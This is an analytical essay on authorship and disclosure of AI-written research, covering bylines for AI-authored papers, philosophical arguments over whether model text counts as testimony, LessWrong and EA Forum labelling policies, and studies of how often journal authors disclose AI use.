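The best-known early test left open who should sign an AI-written paper. Lu and colleagues, including researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, submitted papers by their AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers consented, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. The team planned from the start to withdraw any accepted paper, because researchers hadn't yet settled whether AI-written papers should appear alongside human ones. So the team took responsibility for running the experiment, but nobody had to take responsibility for the claims in the paper that passed review.

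Agents4Science, the 2025 conference that Bianchi, Queen and colleagues describe, reversed the journals' rule by requiring an AI system as first author, with people as co-authors. A human co-author could take responsibility for the work, and readers could tell from the byline that a model had led it. The organisers accepted fewer than 50 of the 315 submissions.

The byline still didn't accurately show who had done the work. By the authors' estimates, AI had done nearly everything in fewer than a quarter of the papers, but the conference required it to be listed first on the rest too. Such a requirement gives people a reason to overstate the AI's share of the work, while a journal's ban on AI authors gives them a reason to understate it. The almost wholly AI-made papers had a lower acceptance rate, which might mean that human involvement helped, but only about seven of them were accepted, too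 few to support a firm conclusion.

*Project Rachel* tested what happens when an AI author has an ordinary-looking identity. Martin Monperrus, Benoit Baudry and Clément Vidal invented a scholar called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". From March 2025 they published more than ten papers under that name, first with a system that summarises research literature and later with an agent running on Claude. They chose topics such as publishing ethics, where a mistake was unlikely to hurt anyone. Preprint servers don't allow AI authors, so the team put the papers on an ordinary web server for Google Scholar to find.

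Every paper stated that Rachel So was an AI scientist, but the Google Scholar profile didn't make this obvious. In August 2025 *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a paper, apparently without knowing that Rachel So was an AI. The team declined and didn't tell the editor why, to avoid disturbing the experiment. Later that month a bachelor's thesis in Sweden cited one of the papers, and the team thinks the student probably didn't realise that its author was an AI.

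These are small results from a single invented scholar, and one invitation is weak evidence about journals in general. But they show that naming the machine isn't enough to record accurately where a paper came from. People assume that a name on a paper belongs to a person, particularly a name like Rachel So. The researchers considered "Rachel AI-Generated" but rejected it because they expected the stigma to put readers off, which suggests that the name they chose worked partly because readers didn't notice it was an AI's. Their own report on the project follows the usual rule. Claude drafted parts of the text, and the byline lists the three humans, who take full responsibility for it.

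### A paper signed by Claude

The hardest case for the rule is an important paper. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page proof, with the byline "Claude, Anthropic", that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved transformation of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space within it that the operator never moves anything out of. The problem is whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs one that doesn't, so the answer is no.

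*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes who did what, based on a note at the end of the paper presenting the proof. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. Nine days before finding the proof, the model had read a construction based on an OpenAI result from October, which solved an easier problem about a special kind of invariant subspace. Both constructions assemble an operator from finite blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart in a way that leaves the operator with invariant subspaces, whereas Claude's links copies of a block through small perturbations, so that no invariant subspaces remain. The paper acknowledges its use of the earlier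 work. It is more informative about credit and origin than most human papers, although Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, notes that Anthropic hasn't said exactly which model found the proof.

The paper appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub and, Antipov reports, on Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Hexagon screens each submission automatically and a human moderator looks at it, but the site doesn't judge whether it is correct. Hexagon lists papers with "Contributed by" before a name, a phrase that can apply to someone who didn't write the paper.

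Readers could check the result for themselves because Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Two further checking programs accepted the main theorems. Anthropic also published a list of small differences between the Lean version and the paper. A computer can't tell whether the Lean statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, so people have to check that, and outsiders did so within days. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from the source files, ran it through three checkers, and expanded every definition to confirm that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. The mathematician Cătălin Badea also posted a step-by-step explanation of the construction on Hexagon.

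This weakens the argument from responsibility, at least for mathematics. Readers want an accountable author partly because they can't check everything themselves and need someone with a reason to be careful. If they can check everything, it matters much less who signed. But readers of Ana's study can't easily retrain sixty models, and no proof checker can confirm that the reported scores are the ones the models got. Most research is closer to Ana's study than to a proof in Lean.

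Anthropic doesn't always present such results this way. In November 2026 one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge described discovering it "working with Claude". Alpöge may have done far more of the work than the researchers who checked the invariant subspace paper, but readers couldn't tell from the names alone, because there is no shared convention for how much a person must contribute to a model's paper to count as its author.

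A journal that follows COPE couldn't publish the invariant subspace paper under its present byline. Somebody at Anthropic would have to sign it instead. ICMJE's criteria might not allow that either, because technical editing, general supervision and reviewing a draft don't make a person an author without a substantial contribution to the work itself. If the researchers only checked the proof and improved its wording, the paper has no eligible author. It would also be awkward to cite, because ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that AI-generated material is not acceptable as a primary source. That rule is written for medical journals, but if a mathematics journal adopted it, its contributors would have to cite Badea's explanation instead, which has a human author but describes a proof that Badea didn't find.

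## Whether machine-written text can serve as testimony

A computer-checked proof requires almost no trust in its author, but most research writing requires some. When a biologist writes that a reagent stopped working after a week in the fridge, readers usually take the biologist's word for it. Philosophers call such a statement testimony, meaning that the speaker offers it as something they believe and that other people may rely on it.

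TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that a language model's text can't serve as testimony. TsviBT is a LessWrong user, and the site's moderators later drew on the essay when they wrote their rules on labelling AI text.

### TsviBT's argument

The essay's synopsis has four steps:

1. When people share words, readers care about the thinking that produced the words as well as the words themselves, and often care about it more.
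2. As of 2025, a language model's text has no such thinking behind it.
3. So the text can't do the work in communication that human text does.
4. So people shouldn't share it as though someone wrote it, and it's unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT cares about the thinking behind a text because readers can't easily verify most of what other people tell them. On this account, a person who asserts something also implies that it is relevant, that they believe it for good reasons, and that they will keep thinking about it if someone asks a question. Readers hold them to this by remembering who has been right about what, so they may trust one colleague on mathematics and another on how to handle people.

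Being able to ask questions also lets readers trace a claim to its source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both repeating what Eve told them, David has one witness instead of two. A model's text would make this hard to discover, because it tends to blend many people's claims without attribution. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a paper on how far models' text tracks the truth, likewise predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of human testimony more consistently than the identity of the sources.

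### Identical texts with different origins

It's natural to reply that the reader only ever sees the text. If two people publish the same words, how could it matter what each was thinking? TsviBT answers that text does not "screen off" thought. The term comes from probability theory. A text would screen off its origin if, once you had read it, learning where it came from told you nothing more about whether some claim H is true:

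P(H | text, origin) = P(H | text)

Suppose Ana, the student with the sixty models, writes that training a model to refuse dangerous requests also made it refuse harmless ones. Ben publishes the same sentence, but he ran no experiments and only asked a chatbot for a plausible finding. The sentence may well be true, but Ben's version reflects only what the existing literature would lead anyone to expect. Ana's is evidence from sixty models, and she can also say how big the effect was and which runs looked odd.

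One commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objected that two processes don't arrive at the same text by chance, so readers should care about whatever shaped both. TsviBT replied that a text may contain only a few bits of relevant information, so a chance match isn't astronomically unlikely, and mentioned the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the third. Switching wins two times in three if the host knows where the prize is and always reveals a goat, but only half the time if the host opened a door at random and happened to reveal one. The contestant sees the same thing in both games, but the odds of winning by switching depend on how the host chose.

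This seems right, but it doesn't show that origin matters for every text. A reader who can check a text's claims directly doesn't need to know where it came from, just as a contestant who could look behind the doors wouldn't need to know anything about the host.

### Text that readers can check

Several commenters made roughly that objection. One wrote that most communication is about the world, and that how well a text matches the world matters much more than what produced it. Another compared two imaginary LessWrong posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about where a simple arithmetical procedure always ends up. Anyone can easily check that the number works. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in interviews at nursing homes. The number is just as valuable if a model produced it,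 but the accounts are worthless if a model made them up, even if no reader could tell.

A third commenter complained that TsviBT's view would make ad hominem attacks respectable. But arguments differ from testimony. You can inspect an argument's premises, so the character of the person making it is mostly irrelevant. A witness asks you to take their word, which is why courts let lawyers question a witness's memory and motives.

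So the claim that readers need the thinking behind a text holds only where they can't easily check the text itself. Even a statement about the world can take a lot of work to check. Ana's finding is an example, and most of her readers will have to rely on her.

### Whether models have the relevant thoughts

Commenters also disputed the claim that there is no thinking behind a model's text. Some argued that a model can write only by simulating an author, so someone is always behind the words. Another held that AI assistants have minds in every testable sense that people do. A more practical reply was that models already look things up, write code and correct themselves during a task.

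TsviBT conceded part of this, saying that models may well have whatever mental states people use for grammar, for choosing between synonyms, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. But according to TsviBT, they lack "distal" states, the deeper processes that generate new concepts and that original science needs. This was more plausible in 2025. Agents now run experiments for up to two days at a time, and Claude has settled the invariant subspace problem, so it is hard to maintain that a model's text never comes from an investigation. However, the investigation still usually stops when the task ends.

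LessWrong's moderators promoted the essay despite disagreeing with its stronger claims about missing mental elements. They thought most of its reasons would still apply if models wrote better and more truthful text. Work in philosophy suggests why. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that under standard theories, a person who testifies must meet three requirements. The speaker must intend to convey the information, other people must be able to judge the speaker as rational and responsible, and it must make sense to trust the speaker, which means the speaker could betray that trust and not merely malfunction. Only the first requirement is directly about the speaker's mind, while the other two concern the speaker's standing with other people.

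Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think that models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. A model could become much more intelligent and still not be open to sanction.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom holds that when you assert something, you commit yourself to defending it and to accepting what follows from it. He imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as you could from a light sensor, but the parrot isn't committed to anything. It doesn't know that a red thing can't also be green. Sparrow and Flenady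 think a model's outputs are like the squawks, and so are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them.

That phrase is too strong if it means that nobody could learn anything from a model without a guarantor. Sparrow and Flenady's own example shows that a reliable parrot is useful, though they would answer that somebody has to observe the parrot over time and take responsibility for calling it reliable. Similarly, a thermometer's maker has usually vouched for it before anyone reads the temperature. This suggests that readers can treat unvouched model text like an instrument reading if they know its error rate on the kind of question at hand, but they usually don't know it for a new research claim.

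*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by considering what people owe to machines. It argues that cooperative speakers respect their listeners by caring about getting things right for them, and that we owe them respect in return. Since we don't owe language models respect, the paper concludes, they can't be cooperative speakers. Anyone who suspects that models deserve respect, as some of TsviBT's commenters clearly do, will reject the premise that we owe them none.

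### Degrees of authorship

TsviBT's conclusion is categorical, but how much people use models varies, from finding a synonym to generating a whole essay. Several commenters pointed out that most serious users fall somewhere in between, often steering the model many times over a long exchange. One gave the example of a person who posts a model's summary of a document with a note saying they reviewed the summary closely and it is good. The note is clearly testimony, even though the summary isn't.

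TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens as the poster changes more of the text, and suggests that thinking hard about a draft improves it only if the poster would have changed whatever they found to be wrong. By this test, an author who checks every line of a model's draft and finds nothing to change may have a better claim to it than one who rewrites half the sentences for style.

TsviBT argues that you should write the text yourself instead of posting a model's. If the model's text contains something surprising that you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to post it, and if you have investigated it, you could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is no reason to post it. But many people understand their results thoroughly and write badly, particularly in a second language, and a commenter made a similar point.

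Polishing can lose information, though. One student described sending rough mathematical ideas to a doctoral supervisor, who keeps running them through a model and sending back versions that look more like a publication but that the student finds garbled. TsviBT would rather read a literally incorrect sentence by someone struggling to express a new idea, because a reader can ask questions and work out what the writer meant.

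### Ghostwriters

People have long published words that somebody else wrote. Voters hold politicians to their speeches even when speechwriters drafted them. Butlin and Viebahn note that an AI system can produce "proxy assertions", which would let a researcher assert something through a model's words much as a company does through its press officer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't settle who is responsible for what they say. That seems a bigger problem for a live chatbot than for a paper, since a paper's named author can read it before anyone else does.

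Ghostwriting shows that a person can make someone else's words their own, but a name at the top of a text doesn't show that they have. Readers of a political speech know roughly how it was written, whereas readers of a research paper expect the named author to know the work. One commenter thought that unlabelled model text was bad manners for the same reason as unlabelled text from a hired ghostwriter, and that nobody had worried about ghostwriters on forums because they were too expensive.

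None of this counts against model text that the poster labels as such. TsviBT objects to sharing it as though a person wrote it, and people often quote a model's output to show how the model behaves. Labels matter because readers easily treat model text as someone's word. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people argue with chatbots, get frustrated when the chatbots are evasive, and cite their answers in discussions. The paper concedes that its evidence is partly introspective and falls short of formal social science.

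### LessWrong's weaker version

In 2026 LessWrong's moderators adopted the essay's conclusion without its claim about machine minds. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* argues that the conclusion follows whenever someone other than the poster produced the text. Plagiarism is bad both because it steals credit and because it misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. In the post's hypothetical example, someone asks an author why they are so confident about a claim, and the author replies that they didn't write that sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident.

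A reader's comment on TsviBT's essay makes the same point, saying that even if models turn out to have minds, their text "is not your testimony". This is a better basis for a rule than the original argument, because no discovery about consciousness could undermine it. It also applies when a model only edits a draft. Models often add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and the moderators think authors miss these changes because the prose doesn't hold their attention. Sparrow and Flenady, following the philosopher John McDowell, distinguish a justification from an exculpation, which helps explain what goes wrong when a reader asks about an altered sentence. Answering "The model wrote it" may excuse the author, but it gives the reader no reason to believe the claim.

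The weaker version does depend on authors not having made the text their own. Neel Nanda, whose dictated posts prompted part of the debate, proposed letting authors state that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it, and said they would cut anything the model added that was false testimony. Such statements would answer the argument if they were reliable. A moderator replied that people, including users with a long record of good contributions, were surprisingly bad at judging this about their own posts. The moderator was willing to consider exceptions for authors who asked before publishing.

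Some evidence supports the moderators' view. When the EA Forum (2026) relied on authors to disclose their AI use, its moderators saw low-effort generated posts that opened by claiming the author had substantially edited and endorsed them. An honest author can also be mistaken. One commenter on LessWrong's policy was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, which they had dictated and had Claude clean up, and hadn't noticed any loss of quality. On rereading the transcripts, the commenter found them basically useless and began rewriting everything by hand. This shows that an author can sincerely endorse a text and change their mind after reading it properly. It isn't a clear case of a model distorting someone's views, because the commenter mostly blamed the dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough.

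### Raemon's and Gwern's standards

Raemon, another LessWrong moderator, is less worried about false "I" statements. In a comment on the policy, Raemon argues that a person who posts something implicitly vouches that each statement in it is interesting and a worthwhile part of a broader conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. This argument applies to some text that TsviBT's argument handles badly. Suppose Ana's agent adds four pages of accurate background on refusal training, none of it presented as Ana's experience. If she wouldn't have thought it worth writing, she has wasted her readers' time. People also pad their papers without AI, but it takes them much longer.

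The essayist Gwern proposes a rule based on the work a person has done on a text, not on whether they believe it. Under Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a person may post raw output as a sample of what a model writes, but must improve anything else before posting it. For a model's answer, this means checking that the references exist and support the claims, and fixing whatever is wrong. For a model's edits, it means checking that each one is an improvement. Gwern proposes this because writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Anyone can paste a question into a chatbot, so a person who passes on the answer unread contributes nothing.

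LessWrong's 2025 policy similarly suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. That is several times as long as one reader would need, but far less than a hundred readers would spend in total.

Gwern's standard lets in heavily machine-written text if someone has made it good, which seems fairer to people who write poorly but check carefully. But readers can't see the effort, and an author can spend an hour improving the prose of a claim they have no reason to believe. As models get better, there will also be more texts that most people can't improve, and for those, checking is the sensible part of the rule.

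### "I was surprised by this result"

LessWrong's moderators give "I was surprised by X" as an example of the testimony they want to protect. They say that if a model wrote such a phrase, usually no amount of editing will make it meaningful testimony. Suppose Ana's agent writes "I was surprised by this result" in her paper, and she reads and approves the draft.

If the sentence is true, it is useful to a reader because it suggests that someone who knows the field expected something else, and that Ana wasn't just looking for what she hoped to find. If she had told the agent that she was surprised, the agent has put her report into words, and the sentence is her testimony. If she had expected the result, approving the sentence makes her responsible for a false statement. The case is harder if Ana had no clear expectation on Friday, then on Monday reads in a fluent sentence that she was surprised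 and thinks that she probably was.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement about itself as evidence that also work well here. The statement must be about the speaker, and the state it reports must be part of the reason it was made. Once Ana approves the sentence, its "I" refers to her, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because her surprise didn't cause the agent to write it. The agent may have included it because papers often contain such sentences.

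When a model writes "this result surprised us" in a draft, the author's approval is still some evidence that the sentence is true, because she could have deleted it. Suppose that 30 of 100 papers have results that surprised their authors. If people write their own papers, perhaps 24 of the 30 surprised authors say so and one of the other 70 says so falsely, so the sentence is true in 24 of the 25 papers that contain it. Now suppose a model puts the sentence in all 100 drafts and the surprised authors leave it in. If the other 70 also leave it in, it is true in 30% of the papers, and a reader learns nothing from it. If 20 of the 70 delete it, it is true in 30 of the remaining 80, or 38%. If 65 delete it, it is true in 30 of the remaining 35, or 86%.

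These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where Nanda and the moderators disagree. Nanda thinks that a careful author would delete nearly every false sentence. The moderators' experience suggests that many authors wouldn't. One plausible reason, given by a participant in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a discussion on the Swift programming language's forum, is that leaving a model's convincing claim unquestioned is psychologically much easier than writing it yourself. The moderators still go too far in saying that editing usually can't help, because that depends on how often authors catch the false sentences, which nobody seems to have measured.

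Readers sometimes get better evidence. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published a LessWrong post written with Claude that included a remark about spending time online unsupervised as a teenager. A commenter cited this as a line whose value depends on a person having lived it. Shlegeris had also posted the draft from before Claude's involvement, and the commenter found the remark there word for word. Ana could similarly write down her prediction before the agent starts. When she later says that she predicted no effect, she could link to the note so that nobody needs to rely on her memory.

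The agent itself may have been surprised. Its log might contain a prediction of no effect, made before it ran the tests, which could be checked. Its description of its state is much weaker evidence. Šekrst traced where two families of small models get their statements about being conscious. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the large body of text used first in training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later, and the models' answers changed with the framing of the question. Those models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the systems that people use for research. Even an accurate report by the agent would be misleading in Ana's paper, because readers would think "I" meant Ana.

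### Checkable and trust-dependent text

Text is checkable if a reader can confirm it with reasonable effort and without relying on anyone's word, and trust-dependent if they can't. TsviBT's argument is weakest for checkable text. The clearest case is a formal proof, since the writer's state of mind doesn't affect whether the steps follow. Code is fairly close, since a reader can run and test it, though a test only covers the cases somebody thought to try. An analysis is checkable if its author posts the data and the program.

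Most papers combine claims a reader can check with claims a reader has to trust. If Ana posts her table of scores, a reader can recompute every average in minutes, but still has to trust the scores and her account of what else she tried. Suppose she reports a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if training had no effect. That is reasonable evidence if she ran one test, but if she ran 20 independent tests and reported the best, there was a 64% chance of finding at least one such result even if training did nothing. The published table and program could be identical in both cases.

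The argument is strongest for statements of judgement, experience and confidence. When a researcher writes that a line of work looks like a dead end, that a model behaved oddly in a way the scores don't capture, or that they are 70% sure of an explanation, the sentence is useful mainly because of what that person has seen and how often they have been right. Much alignment research consists of such sentences. If an AI supplies the 70%, readers who know the researcher's record will use it to judge an estimate the researcher never made.

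## Disclosure and labels

Readers who rely on an author's word need to know which parts of a text the author wrote. The author can disclose how they used AI, or the venue can label the text. Journals mostly use disclosure. LessWrong and the EA Forum have each tried something different, and the EA Forum dropped its disclosure rule after eight weeks.

### What authors have to declare

ICMJE tells medical journals to ask authors at submission whether they used AI. Those who did should describe how in the cover letter and, where it applies, in the paper. Some journals require much more detail. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS, 2026) requires authors to list the specific tasks they used AI for and to name each tool, its provider and its version, so "ChatGPT" alone isn't specific enough. Its rule, updated on 10 April 2026, also separates uses that shaped the content, such as generating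 analysis code, from uses that supported the writing. The journal counts drafting individual passages as support, so it treats AI-written passages as a minor use of AI.

Readers also have to know where to find a disclosure, and journals differ on where it should go. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* covers 32 journals that publish orthopaedic research, checked in March and April 2026. Of the 29 with an AI policy, 28 required disclosure. Eleven required it in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or did not specify a place.

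People also disagree about how much help is worth mentioning. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a three-tier proposal by Resnik and Hosseini. Disclosure would be mandatory if a model produced evidence, analysis or text that affects the conclusions, optional for editing or brainstorming, and unnecessary for incidental help such as a suggested phrase.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form. A human author had to take responsibility even if a model had done the entire study. On 19 November 2025, amid complaints about machine-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed use of models.

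In practice the chairs looked for errors more than for missing declarations. They used detectors to pick out suspicious papers and passed them to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing. Because detectors can be wrong, the chairs promised to act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a hallucinated reference. An author who hid extensive AI use but checked everything carefully was therefore unlikely to be penalised. ICLR reported in March 2026 that it had desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference. It said that at least three people had looked at each case before rejection and that it had offered an appeal.

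ICLR's 2027 paper template includes a sample disclosure in which authors list the tasks they used AI for and the tasks they didn't. This seems like an improvement, because an author who wants to hide AI use now has to write a false sentence instead of leaving one out.

Mirończuk argues that disclosure shows how an author used a model, but not whether the author can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims. A researcher who truthfully declares that a model suggested some of the citations may have read every suggested paper and searched for others, or may have relied on the model's list to decide which studies counted. Similarly, Ana could truthfully write "an agent ran the experiments and drafted the text" on both the paper she checked and the one she never opened.

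### How many authors comply

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) tested whether such rules work. It covered 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their subjects by citation ranking, and the 5,235,012 papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025.

In January 2025, He and Bu looked up journals' rules on authors' use of AI in writing, ignoring rules about images or reviewers. GPT-4o-mini sorted the policies into four classes, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the results, and people settled the disagreements. The researchers found that 3,556 journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned AI writing, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. Because so few journals were in the last two classes, He and Bu compared the 70% that had any policy with the 30% that had none. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

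To estimate how much AI text the papers contained, they counted the adjectives in the abstracts. Models use some adjectives much more often than people do, so the word frequencies in a large group of abstracts should look like a mixture:

observed frequencies = (1 − α) × human frequencies + α × AI frequencies

Here α is the share of AI text. Suppose that "intricate" makes up 1 in 1,000 of the adjectives people write and 11 in 1,000 of those that models write. If it makes up 3 in 1,000 in one month's abstracts, α is 0.2. The actual method uses all the adjectives at once and picks the α that makes the observed counts most likely. It estimates α for a group of papers, but it can't identify which ones a model helped to write or distinguish polishing from drafting. Two other methods based on word counts gave very similar trends, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, while a commercial detector run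 on a small sample agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.66.

The estimated share of AI text rose steeply from 2023, at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu found no significant difference in monthly growth. The rise was fastest in the physical sciences, in non-English-speaking countries and in journals that publish mostly open-access papers, but a policy made no visible difference in any of these comparisons.

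To look for declarations of AI use, they then obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They used software to search for the names of AI tools and phrases about using them, then used a language model to separate help with writing from AI used in the research itself in each matching paragraph. Only 76 of the 75,172 papers, about 0.1%, declared help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but by then the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high.

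At that rate, a reader can learn almost nothing from a missing declaration. If we treat the estimate as a share of papers, about 172 of every 1,000 contained AI writing and 4 declared it. A reader who picks one of the 996 papers without a declaration has a 16.9% chance of getting one with AI writing, compared with 17.2% for a paper picked at random.

The rules also may not have prompted the few declarations. About two-thirds of the declaring papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the 70% of journals that had one. The comparison is rough because journals publish very different numbers of papers.

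Other counts are higher. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* reports that up to 6% of authors submitting to those medical journals disclosed AI use, compared with 5.7% at 49 BMJ Group journals in 2024. Both groups asked authors at submission, and a direct question probably gets more disclosures than an instruction in the author guidelines. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* reports that disclosure in 10,000 biology preprints rose from 54% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Much of the gap presumably arises because this study counts any AI use, while He and Bu counted only help with writing. So 0.1% is too low an estimate of how many authors disclose AI use to anyone, but it may be about right for how many tell readers that a model helped with the writing.

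### Whether the policies failed

In a letter to the journal that published the study, a critic named Wang argued that data on policies from a single date can't establish that the policies failed. The study's data showed which journals had a policy in January 2025, but not when each one had adopted it. A journal that introduced its rule in December 2024 therefore counts as having had one throughout 2023. Many papers were also written before the rule they were counted under, because papers take months to publish.

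Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey by a different group, agree that causation is hard to establish without adoption dates and earlier trends. Suppose editors tend to adopt a policy when they notice many machine-written submissions, so that without the policy, AI text in their journals would have grown faster than elsewhere. If it instead grew at the same pace, the policy may have worked, even though the comparison would show no effect. Testing this would require data on how fast AI text was growing in each journal before it adopted its policy.

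In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) answered on 29 June that they had already acknowledged these limits and weren't estimating the effect of each journal's policy. They were asking whether the policies as a whole had produced restraint or public transparency, and they think the policies have produced neither. Wang had also pointed out that a search of published papers misses disclosures in cover letters and submission systems. He and Bu replied that those disclosures don't help readers.

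The study's claim about transparency is right and doesn't depend on showing causation. Its case on restraint is weaker. Of the 3,585 journals with a policy, all but 27 allow AI writing, so there was little reason to expect less of it in these journals. The study itself suggests that the policies may aim to regulate AI use rather than prevent it.

### Why hiding AI use pays

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know what they have to disclose and that others fear being judged for it. The Scientist quotes Alex Glynn, who wasn't involved in the study, calling non-disclosure "a lie". Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary.

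The fear has some basis. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans about a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants thought delegating to the model was less morally acceptable than delegating to the student, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected worse results. They didn't know whether the researcher had checked the output, and they weren't scientists, so editors and reviewers may react differently.

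If disclosure costs an author readers or a reviewer's goodwill, honest authors pay and dishonest ones don't. Suppose a post gets U readers without a label, L with one, and C if the venue catches the author hiding AI use. If the chance of being caught is p, hiding brings more readers on average whenever

p < (U − L) / (U − C)

Suppose an unlabelled post gets 1,000 readers, a labelled one gets 600, and one whose author is caught hiding AI use gets none. Hiding AI use then brings more readers on average if the chance of being caught is below 40%. If the only penalty is adding the missing label, a caught author still gets 600 readers, so hiding brings more readers on average unless being caught is certain. Many people will disclose anyway because they think it's right. But then the label falls mostly on conscientious authors, and readers who skip labelled work will miss some of the more careful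 AI-assisted writing.

The study of biology preprints fits this worry only loosely. Papers with a working link to their data had 1.36 times the odds of disclosing AI use. If 50% of papers without a link disclosed it, about 58% of papers with one would have. Authors who were more open about their data were therefore somewhat more likely to face any penalty for disclosing AI use.

A venue can discourage authors from hiding AI use by reducing the penalty for disclosing it or by raising the chance of getting caught. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a May 2026 preprint, takes the first approach. It proposes protecting authors from penalties for disclosing, telling reviewers how to interpret a disclosure, distinguishing between kinds of use, and giving authors a way to complain. That could work for reviewers, who take instructions from an editor, but a forum can't instruct its readers to judge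 disclosed work fairly.

Some people want to require authors to disclose every prompt and output. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that journals couldn't enforce this rule, that the people it is aimed at would often get around it, and that even honest researchers would sometimes be unable to comply.

### LessWrong's marked blocks

LessWrong's rule was in force by 7 May 2026, when the EA Forum's moderators compared it with their own. It replaced a policy that effectively banned AI writing. LessWrong's moderators admit they enforced that policy fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

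Authors put text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a block with the model's name at the top, and leave lightly edited text outside it. A detector scans everything outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold. The check now applies to established users as well as new ones, and the moderators announced that they would lower the threshold.

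Blocks are therefore a legitimate way to publish a lot of AI text, at least for established users. A newcomer whose first post is mostly blocks probably won't get it approved.

In the formula, rejection reduces C to zero, and the scan raises p. But the label still has drawbacks. Neel Nanda said that if a rule had required blocks around several well-known posts, people would in practice have broken it, or posted on a personal blog and perhaps linked to it from LessWrong. A moderator answered that the design was meant to be unobtrusive and to show that including a lot of model text is fine. Nanda still expected to read a block as a sign that the text was probably junk.

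The unobtrusive design also caused problems. The blocks differ from ordinary text mainly in their typeface, and several readers couldn't tell where one ended. Another reader, who follows the site through a feed, couldn't see the blocks at all.

### The EA Forum's two versions

The EA Forum began by requiring authors, from 7 May 2026, to say at the top of a post if it contained AI-written text. The moderators rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also decided against relying on votes alone, because readers can spend a long time on a polished post before realising it contains only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

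Tremlett and Francis knew that the note would put some people off. The commenter Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that authors might avoid useful ways of working with AI to escape the disclaimer, even if their posts got worse. Tremlett replied that the note was partly meant to discourage people slightly from using AI for final drafts, and that posts would rarely get worse as a result. Another commenter asked to put the note lower down, since the first line of an essay should catch the reader's interest. Tremlett disagreed, because the note was there so that readers wouldn't get halfway through a post before learning that a model wrote it.

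Under this rule, the disclosure note was a poor guide to which posts were worth reading. Some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added notes they didn't need, and one commenter thought the warning box in the editor was scaring them into it. Meanwhile, people who posted low-effort generated text understated AI's role, giving the assurances of heavy editing mentioned earlier.

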